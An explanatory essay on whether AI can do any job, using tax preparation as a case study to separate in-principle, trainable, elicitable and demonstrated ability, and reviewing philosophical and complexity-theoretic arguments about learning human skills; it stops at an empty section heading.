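# Can AI Do Any Job? What Capability Evidence Shows About Automation

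## What it means to say that AI can do a job

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Looms, tractors and office software each took over some paid work, and artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of how much reading, writing, calculating and deciding machines can take over. The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and equip with tools for tasks such as searching files, filling in forms and writing software. Someone who says that such a system "can do" an accountant's job may mean that it has already done the work, that developers could train it to, that employers will soon use it in place of accountants, or only that it is possible in principle. Each claim needs different evidence, and people often cite evidence for one in support of another.

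### Jobs, occupations and tasks

A job is one person's bundle of tasks and responsibilities, and an occupation is a statistical class of similar jobs. Economists who study automation mostly analyze tasks. In a review of methods for predicting automation, the research group Epoch AI quotes the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Examples include moving an object, performing a calculation and resolving a discrepancy. Economists prefer to study tasks because technology rarely eliminates a whole occupation. Software, for instance, has changed most of what secretaries do in a day without eliminating the occupation.

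Much of this research takes its task descriptions from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET covers 923 occupations, which represent more than 55,000 jobs, and contains over 19,000 task statements. Its analysts group these statements under about 2,000 broader activities, which they group under 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. Researchers can therefore compare occupations whose tasks are worded differently. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), 912 occupations now have data from job-holders and occupational experts, including ratings of each task's importance and frequency.

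O*NET's entry for tax preparers, for example, puts their number in the United States at 90,600 in 2024 and lists twelve tasks. Preparers interview clients, review financial records, work out which deductions and credits apply, compute the tax and complete the forms. They also explain tax law, advise on future tax planning, look up unusual cases, check forms that other people have prepared, set fees and schedule appointments. Nine in ten respondents called exactness "extremely important" in the job.

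Epoch AI distinguishes three effects that technology can have on a task, and notes that much of the literature on measuring automatability conflates them. Under full automation, the technology performs the task itself. Under partial automation, a worker still performs it, but faster. Under deskilling, the task needs less skill than before. Tax AI, a system that OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms, is an example of partial automation. It drafts returns from clients' documents, and accountants correct and approve the drafts. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system saves about a third of preparation time. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Frequently asked questions* for preparers includes an example of deskilling, in which four associates walk taxpayers through a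 step-by-step software interview and the owner of the business checks and signs the results. Fully automating one task only partially automates the job. Tax software, for example, has long done the arithmetic, while the preparer does the rest.

### Four senses of "can"

In-principle ability takes the least evidence to establish. It means that no law of nature or logic prevents some machine from doing the work, whatever the time and cost. This is easy to defend for much of tax preparation, since computing a tax means following written rules. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab wrote 3,142 such rules in executable form for a benchmark called *TaxLab*, and a certified public accountant (CPA) validated each one against its legal source. A computer that runs the rules on a taxpayer's facts produces a completed return. Refuting the in-principle claim would require finding one of the twelve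 tasks that no machine could ever perform. The most likely candidate is holding the identification number required of anyone who prepares federal returns for pay, which the IRS issues only to individuals aged 18 or over. If holding that number is part of the job, software cannot do the job by definition. It seems more useful to treat the requirement as a rule about who may do the work, which leaves open whether software is able to do it.

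Trainable ability means that developers could train a system to do the work with known methods and data they can obtain. This does not follow from in-principle ability, because a machine may be possible even if nobody knows how to build it. In tax work, the prospects differ from task to task. One common method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system attempts a task repeatedly and developers adjust it according to a score of the result. Completed returns are easy to score because DAPLab's rules yield a correct return for any facts they cover, and accounting firms keep returns that a professional has corrected and filed. Advice on future tax planning has no such correct answers to check against, and a client may not learn for years whether it was good. For the trainability claim to be true of tax preparers, known methods and obtainable records must be enough to bring a system up to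 a professional's standard on all twelve tasks. Access to those records is limited. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that the IRS, in a June 2026 bulletin, pointed to civil and criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure of tax return information.

Elicitable ability means that an existing model would complete the work if given better tools, better instructions or a larger budget, without new training. Trainable ability does not guarantee this, since developers may not yet have trained a system that could do the work. Elicitable ability is hard to judge because a low score can result from how the model was tested. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models between ten and a thousand times the published default budget of tokens (the word fragments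 that a model reads and writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores in mathematics, cybersecurity and command-line work kept rising well past the usual budgets, while some other benchmarks gained less. In some runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. The runs without this feedback are a better guide to office work, where a tax preparer, for example, gets no such help before filing.

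What an AI can do depends on its tools and instructions as well as its budget. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. In TaxLab, access to IRS documents raised the share of returns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got entirely right by 7.3 percentage points. The change was larger in the Tax AI pilot, where the share of returns with at least 75% of their fields correct rose from a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks. The fixes that Srinivasan and colleagues describe were to the software around the model, such as which source documents it selects and where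 it enters values.

Eliciting and training overlap. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) separates elicitation from creation by a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviors that the model can practically produce within a finite budget. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives almost any string of words, including a perfect tax return, some tiny probability. Training that stays close to the original model mostly changes the probabilities of behaviors it can already produce. In the idealized case, it multiplies the probability of each response by exp(R/β), up to a common scaling factor, where R is the reward for the response and β sets how tightly the training holds the model to its old behavior. A response that starts out a thousand times rarer than another overtakes it only if its reward is higher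 by about 6.9β. Li and Liu count this training as elicitation because it makes a rare behavior common without adding a new one to the accessible support. The stricter definition of elicitation, which allows no new training, is easier to apply because anyone with access to the model can try other tools and budgets.

The elicitability claim is true of tax preparers if some arrangement of tools, instructions and budget would bring an existing model up to standard. Showing that the claim is false is much harder, because a model that fails under one arrangement might succeed under another. *Frontier Lag* (2026) even holds that a capability claim without an account of how the testers elicited the ability is only a claim about a testing configuration. A score that stays flat over a wide range of budgets is better evidence of inability than a single low score, though McFadyen and colleagues caution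 that a time limit or a cap on turns can also keep scores flat.

An ability has been demonstrated only when an existing system has completed the work to a stated standard, in a test or in use. An ability that could be drawn out of a system, but has not been yet, remains a prediction. TaxLab provides a demonstration for part of the tax preparer's job. In each of its 55 invented cases, the system gets some of a taxpayer's facts, a collection of IRS guidance, an empty return and 30 minutes. It has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of returns, the best result of nine models. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, filled in 91.9% of the checked fields correctly and met a looser standard, getting the final outcome right, in 81.8% of returns. The test does not cover explaining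 the law, planning for later years or reviewing other people's forms.

Success at calculation does not carry over evenly to the rest of tax work either. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on corporate tax questions, most of which fall outside the tax preparer's occupation, and records a top score of 88% for calculations, while no model passes 74% on forms and filings. Tax AI processed 7,000 real returns in one season, but accountants reviewed them, so this shows that it can draft returns under review. The claim that AI can do the whole job would be true if a system had taken real clients from first interview to finished return, and done the other tasks on the list, as well as a competent preparer does. No published test or pilot described here shows this.

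### From ability to use

Whether employers will adopt an AI system is a separate question from whether it can do a job, and depends on costs, law and customers as much as on the technology. Manning's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* lists staff training, process changes and capital investment among the factors that can delay adoption even where AI would make workers more productive. AI systems have passed the bar exam, as The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* notes, but this has not displaced lawyers. In tax preparation, the rules on signing returns are another barrier. The individual preparer who signs a return has primary responsibility for its accuracy, and the IRS bulletin told practitioners that final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals". A firm could therefore still have to pay someone to review and sign returns even if its AI system never made a mistake.

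Taxpayers can get around this by preparing their own returns with AI, since the rules on identification numbers apply to paid preparers. They do not seem to be becoming more willing to do so. The Tax Adviser's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) reports a survey for an invoicing company in which 37% of respondents said they would consider trusting AI over hiring a professional, down from 43% a year earlier. The survey measured attitudes, and people's behavior may differ.

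Firms can also adopt AI before it is able to do the job. When the Crete firms started using Tax AI, three in four returns had fewer than 75% of their fields correct, but the firms used it anyway because accountants were there to correct the drafts. Thrive Holdings describes itself as an owner and operator of such businesses, which presumably made the decision easier. The adoption claim is true of tax preparers if firms routinely give the preparers' work to a system, and false if firms leave capable systems unused because of cost, liability or distrust. Whether firms then employ fewer preparers is a separate question. Srinivasan and colleagues describe one senior accountant whose preparation time fell from 180 hours to 15. She used part of the time saved to call every client and the rest to take on new clients and services.

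### "Any job", and the terms left unsaid

"AI can do any job" may mean that for each job some possible AI system could do it, or that one system exists that can do every job. The second claim is stronger, since a separate system for each job would make only the first true. Tax AI took about six weeks and a good deal of engineering to handle rental properties with 90% precision and recall, although its builders could reuse much of that work on other schedules. If every occupation in O*NET needs many such efforts, automation will proceed job by job, with more engineering each time, whereas a single general system would spare employers most of that work. The same ambiguity arises within one job, because there may be a system for each of the tax preparer's twelve tasks but none that can carry a client's case through all of them.

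Both readings also leave out terms that decide whether the claim is true, including the date and the cost. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the inputs for 51 federal returns, and in July 2025 the best model computed fewer than a third correctly. By autumn 2026, the best model in TaxLab got nearly two-thirds entirely right, even though it also had to ask for missing facts. The cases and scoring differ, so the two results do not show a trend, but "AI cannot do taxes" means little without a date. Cost matters because a model that succeeds only on a thousand times the usual budget can do the job, but a human preparer may still be cheaper.

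The quality standard matters too, as the gap between TaxLab's 64.0% and 81.8% shows. So does reliability, which covers both how often a system fails and where. Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate, and a firm that knew this could have a person check that deduction with particular care. Supervision also matters, because "can do the job" may mean alone or with an accountant reading every page. Finally, a speaker may or may not be counting physical work. Leaving it out hardly affects claims about tax preparers but greatly affects claims about roofers, and many people who say "any job" mean any job done at a computer. A claim with all these terms specified might be that by April 2028, a system will complete 99 in 100 individual federal returns without error, with nobody checking, for less than a preparer charges now.

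Philosophers who study ability distinguish what an agent could do under ideal conditions from what it can do in practice, and views on whether AI can do a job differ in a similar way. Some people think machines can in principle learn every job that people do. Many economists instead use task descriptions to score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could affect its tasks. Other writers think the right question is what developers can train a system to do. Others set a stricter standard and accept only completed work as evidence, so they test AI on real projects. Some object to all of these approaches because a system could do every task listed for a job and still not be doing the job.

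## Ability under ideal conditions and ability in practice

The claim that AI can do any job resembles several older claims that few people consider exaggerated. Computer scientists hold that a Turing machine can compute any computable function. Linguists hold that a speaker can understand sentences of any length, and schoolteachers hold that a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two numbers. No physical machine or living person could do everything these claims describe, because each describes ability under ideal conditions. How far each claim applies in practice depends on which practical limits those conditions leave out.

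### Three idealized claims

A Turing machine is an imaginary device the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. Turing argued that such devices can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Mathematicians call a function computable if some Turing machine can work it out for every input. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems.

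Within the class, the claim does not account for limits on time and memory, since the machine has unlimited tape and no deadline. A calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is computable, but a computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish it. The claim also does not account for the work of finding the rules. Turing showed that one universal machine can imitate any other machine, but someone must first write that machine's table of rules on the universal machine's tape.

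The claim about sentences comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another any number of times, so a description of what speakers know includes no maximum sentence length. Real listeners do have a limit, and many fail to follow "The clerk that the auditor that the firm hired questioned resigned", although it is grammatical.

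In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) attributes such failures to limited working memory and attention, which have little to do with knowledge of English. Chomsky's idealization sets aside these limits and slips such as "I swimmed yesterday", but not the knowledge itself. An English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge, and a better memory would not help.

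A person who already knows long multiplication can multiply any two numbers, if we ignore limits on time and paper, fatigue and slips. The method is the same for a hundred digits as for three, but multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, plus the additions. Two three-digit numbers need nine products, and two hundred-digit numbers need 10,000. At two seconds per product, the larger problem takes five and a half hours without a break. Someone who gets 999 of every 1,000 products right would make no slips in the smaller problem about 99% of the time, but would manage this in the larger one only about once in 22,000 tries.

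### Reading a failure and reading a success

Idealization can excuse any failure, because someone who believes a machine has an ability can always blame the test. Firestone borrows a remedy from developmental psychology, where researchers change the test to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure remains. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed them objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. Similarly, because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, trainers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

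Firestone draws three rules for comparing people with machines, and illustrates them with image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it, and some researchers took this as a sign of a deep difference from human vision. Elsayed and colleagues passed the images through a model of the human retina first. The changes needed to fool the classifiers then became visible, and a cat altered to pass for a dog also fooled people who saw it briefly.
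- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some classifiers label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list, however, and when Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of the same labels, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past some critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Machines seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. With patches selected by testing machines, Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop in machines.

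Some failures remain after such adjustments. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million examples. People and machines chose between the same two answers, the images were simple, and poor eyesight could not explain why people did better. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the capacity to do the task. That conclusion applies only to networks of that design, and other machines may be able to do it.

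*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, turns the same idea into a measurement. The researchers break a problem into tasks, some of which depend on others. They then measure the success rate on a task when the model works alone, when it receives correct answers to the earlier tasks, and when it receives false ones. Suppose a model working alone miscalculates a tax deduction but gets it right when someone supplies the correct income figures. In that case, the model can apply the rule, and the error came from reading the client's documents. The result helps a developer see what to fix, but a firm using the model still gets a wrong return.

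A single failure is not enough for either diagnosis. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some accidental causes of failure, such as ambiguous wording or an error in the software that extracts the model's answer. It therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items.

The opposite mistake is to infer general competence from one good performance. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) pointed out that the chess programs of the time could beat every human player but could not explain why one move was better than another, or teach a beginner except by playing against them. He made the same point about software that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but could not tell a robot where to reach to pick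 the baby up.

Brooks, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, explains why people make this mistake. When a person does one task well, observers can usually guess what else that person can do, because human abilities tend to come together. The same guess fails for a machine, whose abilities may be far narrower. The blog post *Performance and Competence* describes a university teacher who used to infer from a good paragraph that the student had read the book. The teacher stopped inferring this after ChatGPT produced such paragraphs within minutes.

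Brooks's examples have aged, and later models have made outdated his claim in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that language models cannot reason at all. His warning about the inference does not depend on that claim. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar problem with BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but McCoy and colleagues found that three shortcuts largely explained the scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance fell on examples for which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

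Professional exam results can be misread in the same way. Examiners test part of what a lawyer needs and can presumably rely on human candidates to have much of the rest, such as the ability to follow a client's story. A model's passing score is good evidence that it can answer the exam's questions, but much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish having an ability from being in a position to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives the example of a trained tennis player at the service line with a ball and racquet. She has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. If she were miles from any court and had no racquet, she would still have the general ability but not the specific one.

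An employer needs a model with the specific ability to do the work under the employer's actual conditions. A model that prepares tax returns well in a test cannot prepare a particular client's return if the firm's software gives it no access to the client's documents. Harding and Sharadin discuss a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful answer. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, but the product cannot deliver them to customers.

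A person or system can also have a specific ability without the general one. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorized which vases are which. He could not judge a vase he had never seen, but he would still be useful to an auctioneer who handled only the vases he knows. Similarly, a system that can handle only wages and a standard deduction might do all the work of a firm whose clients have no other income. The firm could automate that work even though the system could not prepare tax returns in general.

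### What a model would do if it tried

A traditional philosophical account is that a person has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections that this test rules out abilities people have and grants abilities they lack. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely still has the ability to make such putts. For the second objection, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone who would take a piece of red candy if they chose to, but who has a pathological aversion that makes them unable to choose it.

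Harding and Sharadin adapt the account to language models. They hold that a model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Because success only has to be reliable, a golfer who sinks most easy putts still counts as able to sink them. A model "tries" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't presuppose that the model has intentions.

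Harding and Sharadin propose a test for this, in which the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. A model told to reply 57 to every question would also answer correctly, but its answer would not change with the numbers. They also describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any given correct answer, yet it has almost no abilities.

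To evaluate a model in this way, researchers give it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and calculate the success rate on the rest for each set. They use the highest rate as the result. This rate is close to a measure of elicitable ability, because neither a poor prompt nor a refusal counts against the model. A model trained to decline questions about personal tax, for example, may still be able to answer them.

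Lehrer's candy example is a problem here too. If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt an answer, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it can. Harding and Sharadin accept this and suggest also requiring that the model have some practical likelihood of trying. They also recommend reporting how often a model tries, when that matters in practice. It matters to an employer because a model that attempts 80% of cases and succeeds in 90% of those completes only 72% of the work.

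### One success and reliable success

Suppose a model attempts every tax return and gets 70% right. Whether it "can" prepare returns depends on how often it must succeed to count as reliable. Harding and Sharadin set no general figure and let the threshold vary with the ability, since even one instance of hate speech may be a concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Romy Jaster's account likewise requires success in a "sufficiently high" proportion of relevant situations.

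*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for a model if the probability of success is close to zero, and as within the model's reliable ability if the probability is above a chosen minimum. The imagined model can prepare tax returns if the minimum is 60% but not if it is 90%, so anyone who claims that a model can do a task has to state the minimum.

The choice of measure matters more with repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and the chance that all five succeed is p⁵.

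| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95.1% |

Researchers report both kinds of figure as what a model "can do", so the model with a 70% success rate may appear nearly perfect or very poor. The 99.8% figure applies when someone can easily recognize the correct attempt. A proof-checking program can do this in mathematics, but a taxpayer with five conflicting returns usually can't tell which one is right. Choosing whichever answer appears at least three times would give the taxpayer the right one 83.7% of the time. The 16.8% figure applies to a preparer who has five clients in a row and must get every return right. To have a 99% chance of doing that, the preparer would need a success rate of about 99.8% on each return.

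These calculations assume independence, which an average success rate does not establish. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two models that attempt each of ten tasks four times. The first model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks on some attempts but none of them every time. Both could average 60%. Further attempts don't help the first model, but they let the second solve nearly every task at least once.

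The same is true of a 70% average. A model might get seven out of ten kinds of return right every time and the other three wrong every time. For a return picked at random from the ten kinds, the model would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and the same chance of succeeding all five times. A firm would probably prefer this model to one that fails unpredictably, because the firm could send the three difficult kinds to a person.

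Brooks considers a single success a weak basis for predictions. In a mid-2026 post about robots that help elderly people, he describes a solid demonstration as "one that works again and again". In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he adds that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first.

### From an idealized claim to a prediction

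An idealized claim supports a practical prediction if people can name the limits it ignores, estimate their size, and include them in the calculation. Multiplication meets this standard. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, so a person who spends two seconds on each and gets one in a thousand wrong will need about half a minute, plus time for the additions, and will get all the products right about 98% of the time.

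Computer scientists do something similar for Turing's claim by studying how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. A computer can sort a million names in a moment, but checking every possible order for 30 deliveries would take more than eight quadrillion years at a billion orders a second. Predictions about which sentences readers will fail to follow are rougher, although an editor can make them well enough.

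The claim that "AI can do any job" leaves out limits that are fairly easy to name, including the cost of running the system, its error rate, the time and data needed to build it, and its access to clients and their records. It is harder to establish how large these limits are. In tax preparation, DAPLab has measured how often models complete its invented returns correctly, and a firm can find out what it costs to run a model. But there seem to be no comparable figures for how often a model gives good advice about later tax years, or how much data developers would need to teach it to do so. Without such figures, nobody can account for these limits well enough to say when, or at what price, a system will do the whole job.

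The analogy also fails more fundamentally because extra time and memory do not give a model a skill it has never learned. A person who can multiply three-digit numbers can multiply hundred-digit numbers with extra time and paper because they already know the rule. But extra time and memory do not enable an English speaker to speak Mandarin, which they "can" speak only in the sense of being able to learn it. Aristotle made the same distinction between a person who is able to learn grammar and one who knows it but is not using it.

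*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws this line for AI models, calling capabilities latent if they can be elicited and absent if they require training. The claims about sentences and multiplication concern something like a latent capability, since the knowledge is already there, while many claims about jobs concern absent ones. Harding and Sharadin count a further-trained model as a new model, which implies that a claim about a skill that still requires training is about a model that does not exist yet. They allow that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

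Jobs also differ from multiplication in how success is judged. Any two numbers, however long, have one correct product, but tax-planning advice has no such answer to check against. Anyone who claims that a system can advise any client therefore needs to say what counts as successful advice.

Turing proved that his universal machine could imitate every other machine, but no one has proved that known training methods will find every skill a job requires. This matters if the analogy is applied to learning instead of to the jobs themselves. General training methods could then correspond to the universal machine, and skills to its tables of rules. But the universal machine is given a finished table, whereas training has to find the skill from examples or scores, which may be scarce or expensive. The case for "any job" therefore has to rest on evidence about learning, including the fact that human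 brains can learn the skills jobs require.

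## The view that every job can be learned in principle

People do every existing job with brains and bodies made of ordinary matter. Some researchers think this shows that an artificial system could do every job too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2025 speech at the University of Toronto. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why "a digital brain" could not do the same things.

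The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reached a similar conclusion at a 2017 conference on the economics of AI. In the edited transcript, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he sees no "reason to set limits on what AI can do", provided it has sufficient data. He describes the brain as a computer "made of meat", noisy but extraordinarily efficient, and adds that "there is no magic there".

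### The argument from the brain

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a physical system, and the skill that people bring to their work comes from the brain and the rest of the body.
2. People do every existing job, and they had to learn most of the skills involved.
3. If one physical system can learn to do some work, people could in principle build another that learns to do it.
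4. Therefore, for every existing job, some possible artificial system could learn to do it.

A critic can reject the conclusion without believing in an immaterial mind. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever match human intelligence, yet they describe their position as a version of strict materialism. Most of the dispute is over whether people could build a second system with the brain's abilities.

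One defense of that premise relies on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Another relies on a theorem about neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern AI. A large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, to any chosen accuracy, over a bounded range of inputs. If doing a job amounts to producing a suitable output for each input, some network can represent the job. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem does not show that training on finite data would find that network.

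The premise can hold without either result, because a replacement only has to do the work. Forklifts lift pallets and tax software adds up returns without anything resembling muscles or neurons.

### Tasks that once seemed to need a person

Supporters also point to past predictions that failed. Kahneman gives the example of the board game Go, which people had expected AI to need another ten years to master. By his account, it took less time "by an order of magnitude". He also saw no reason to leave judgment to people. A simple equation fitted to a clinician's predictions predicts outcomes better than the clinician does, because it always gives the same answer for the same case.

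More recent examples come from work that is closer to a profession. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) is skeptical about the deepest kind of creativity, but grants that AI agents already produce valuable, novel and surprising results, and that language models can carry out the steps needed to prove new theorems. Landgrebe and Smith call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering, provided people review the output carefully. In 2021 they had argued that AI models could not emulate dialogue, because the speakers' intentions keep shifting. The models in DAPLab's tax test now manage at least a narrow sort of dialogue when they question the simulated taxpayer.

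This record is a good reason to distrust any particular list of tasks that only humans can do, but it is weaker evidence that no such task exists. Go, exams and theorems all have answers that someone can check, which may not be true of the tasks that machines have not yet mastered.

### What the conclusion leaves open

The conclusion doesn't specify when every job could be automated or how much it would cost, and it would be true even if automating the last job took five hundred years. It also supports only the weaker reading of "any job", which allows a different system for each job. No single person has learned every job, so the human example doesn't show that a single system could.

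The argument also does not show that current training methods are good enough. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in the first five years of life, while developers trained the latest language models of early 2024 on some 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as much. The comparison supports the argument by showing that a physical system can learn a language from far less data than current models use, but it also shows that known methods do not come close to matching that system. Evolution may explain part of the difference, since a child's brain starts with a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to develop.

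Sutskever, quoted in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", but he considers this a solvable research problem. According to the paper, a system that could learn during a task, as people do, would probably require an architectural breakthrough, not just larger models.

The brain does skilled work on little power, but an artificial system with the same skills might need far more. Some jobs also depend on a body. A roofer needs hands, balance and a sense of how much weight a rafter will bear. Bodies are physical too, so the argument extends to roofers, but a system that replaced one would have to include a robot. Landgrebe and Smith think AI cannot acquire this kind of unconscious practical skill because nobody could ever collect the data to train it. Human apprentices acquire it through practice, so the data must at least be available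 to a learner with a suitable body.

### A proof that learning human behavior is infeasible

A stronger challenge is that no one could produce a machine with human abilities by training, even though such a machine is possible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove this mathematically.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program that behaves like a human. She can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in given situations. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The only limit on her program is a maximum length, K.

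Her target is also very easy. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviors, of which ten would be humanlike in a given situation. A program that picked at random would choose a humanlike one 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia succeeds if her program beats that rate by a small margin, and her method only has to produce such a program some of the time. In symbols, if B is the set of all behaviors and Bₛ the set of humanlike ones in situation s, her program A must satisfy

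Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They ask whether any method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call problems without such a method intractable, because the time required soon exceeds anything practical.

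The proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which doesn't involve human behavior. The solver receives pairs, each containing a string of bits and a single bit, and must determine which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong.

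van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some efficient method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as "situations" and the single bits as "behaviors", and give these pairs to the method.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a single run succeeds only 1% of the time, 500 independent runs will include a success more than 99% of the time.
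5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently and with high probability. Hirahara showed that this is infeasible, so the method in the first step cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that departs from human behavior in a vast number of situations. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because an efficient way to build and combine the pieces would be an efficient way to build the whole.

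Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. The method was supposed to learn from examples of human behavior, but the proof gives it pairs from an arbitrary source. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on arbitrary strings of bits, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof does work if the method has to learn from any source, but then it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

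To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do more than a decade ago. The same substitution would even imply that machines cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

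Human behavior has regularities that a learning method can use. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Convolutional networks succeeded with photographs partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. A repaired proof would need to describe human behavior in precise mathematical terms and show that no learning method could exploit its structure. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a proof is impossible, or that training will succeed.

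His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Even a repaired version might not apply to jobs, because employers need work that meets a standard rather than behavior that resembles a human's. A tax return, for example, has to be correct, so a system that prepares returns is better if it doesn't make a human preparer's typical mistakes.

### Systems too complex to model

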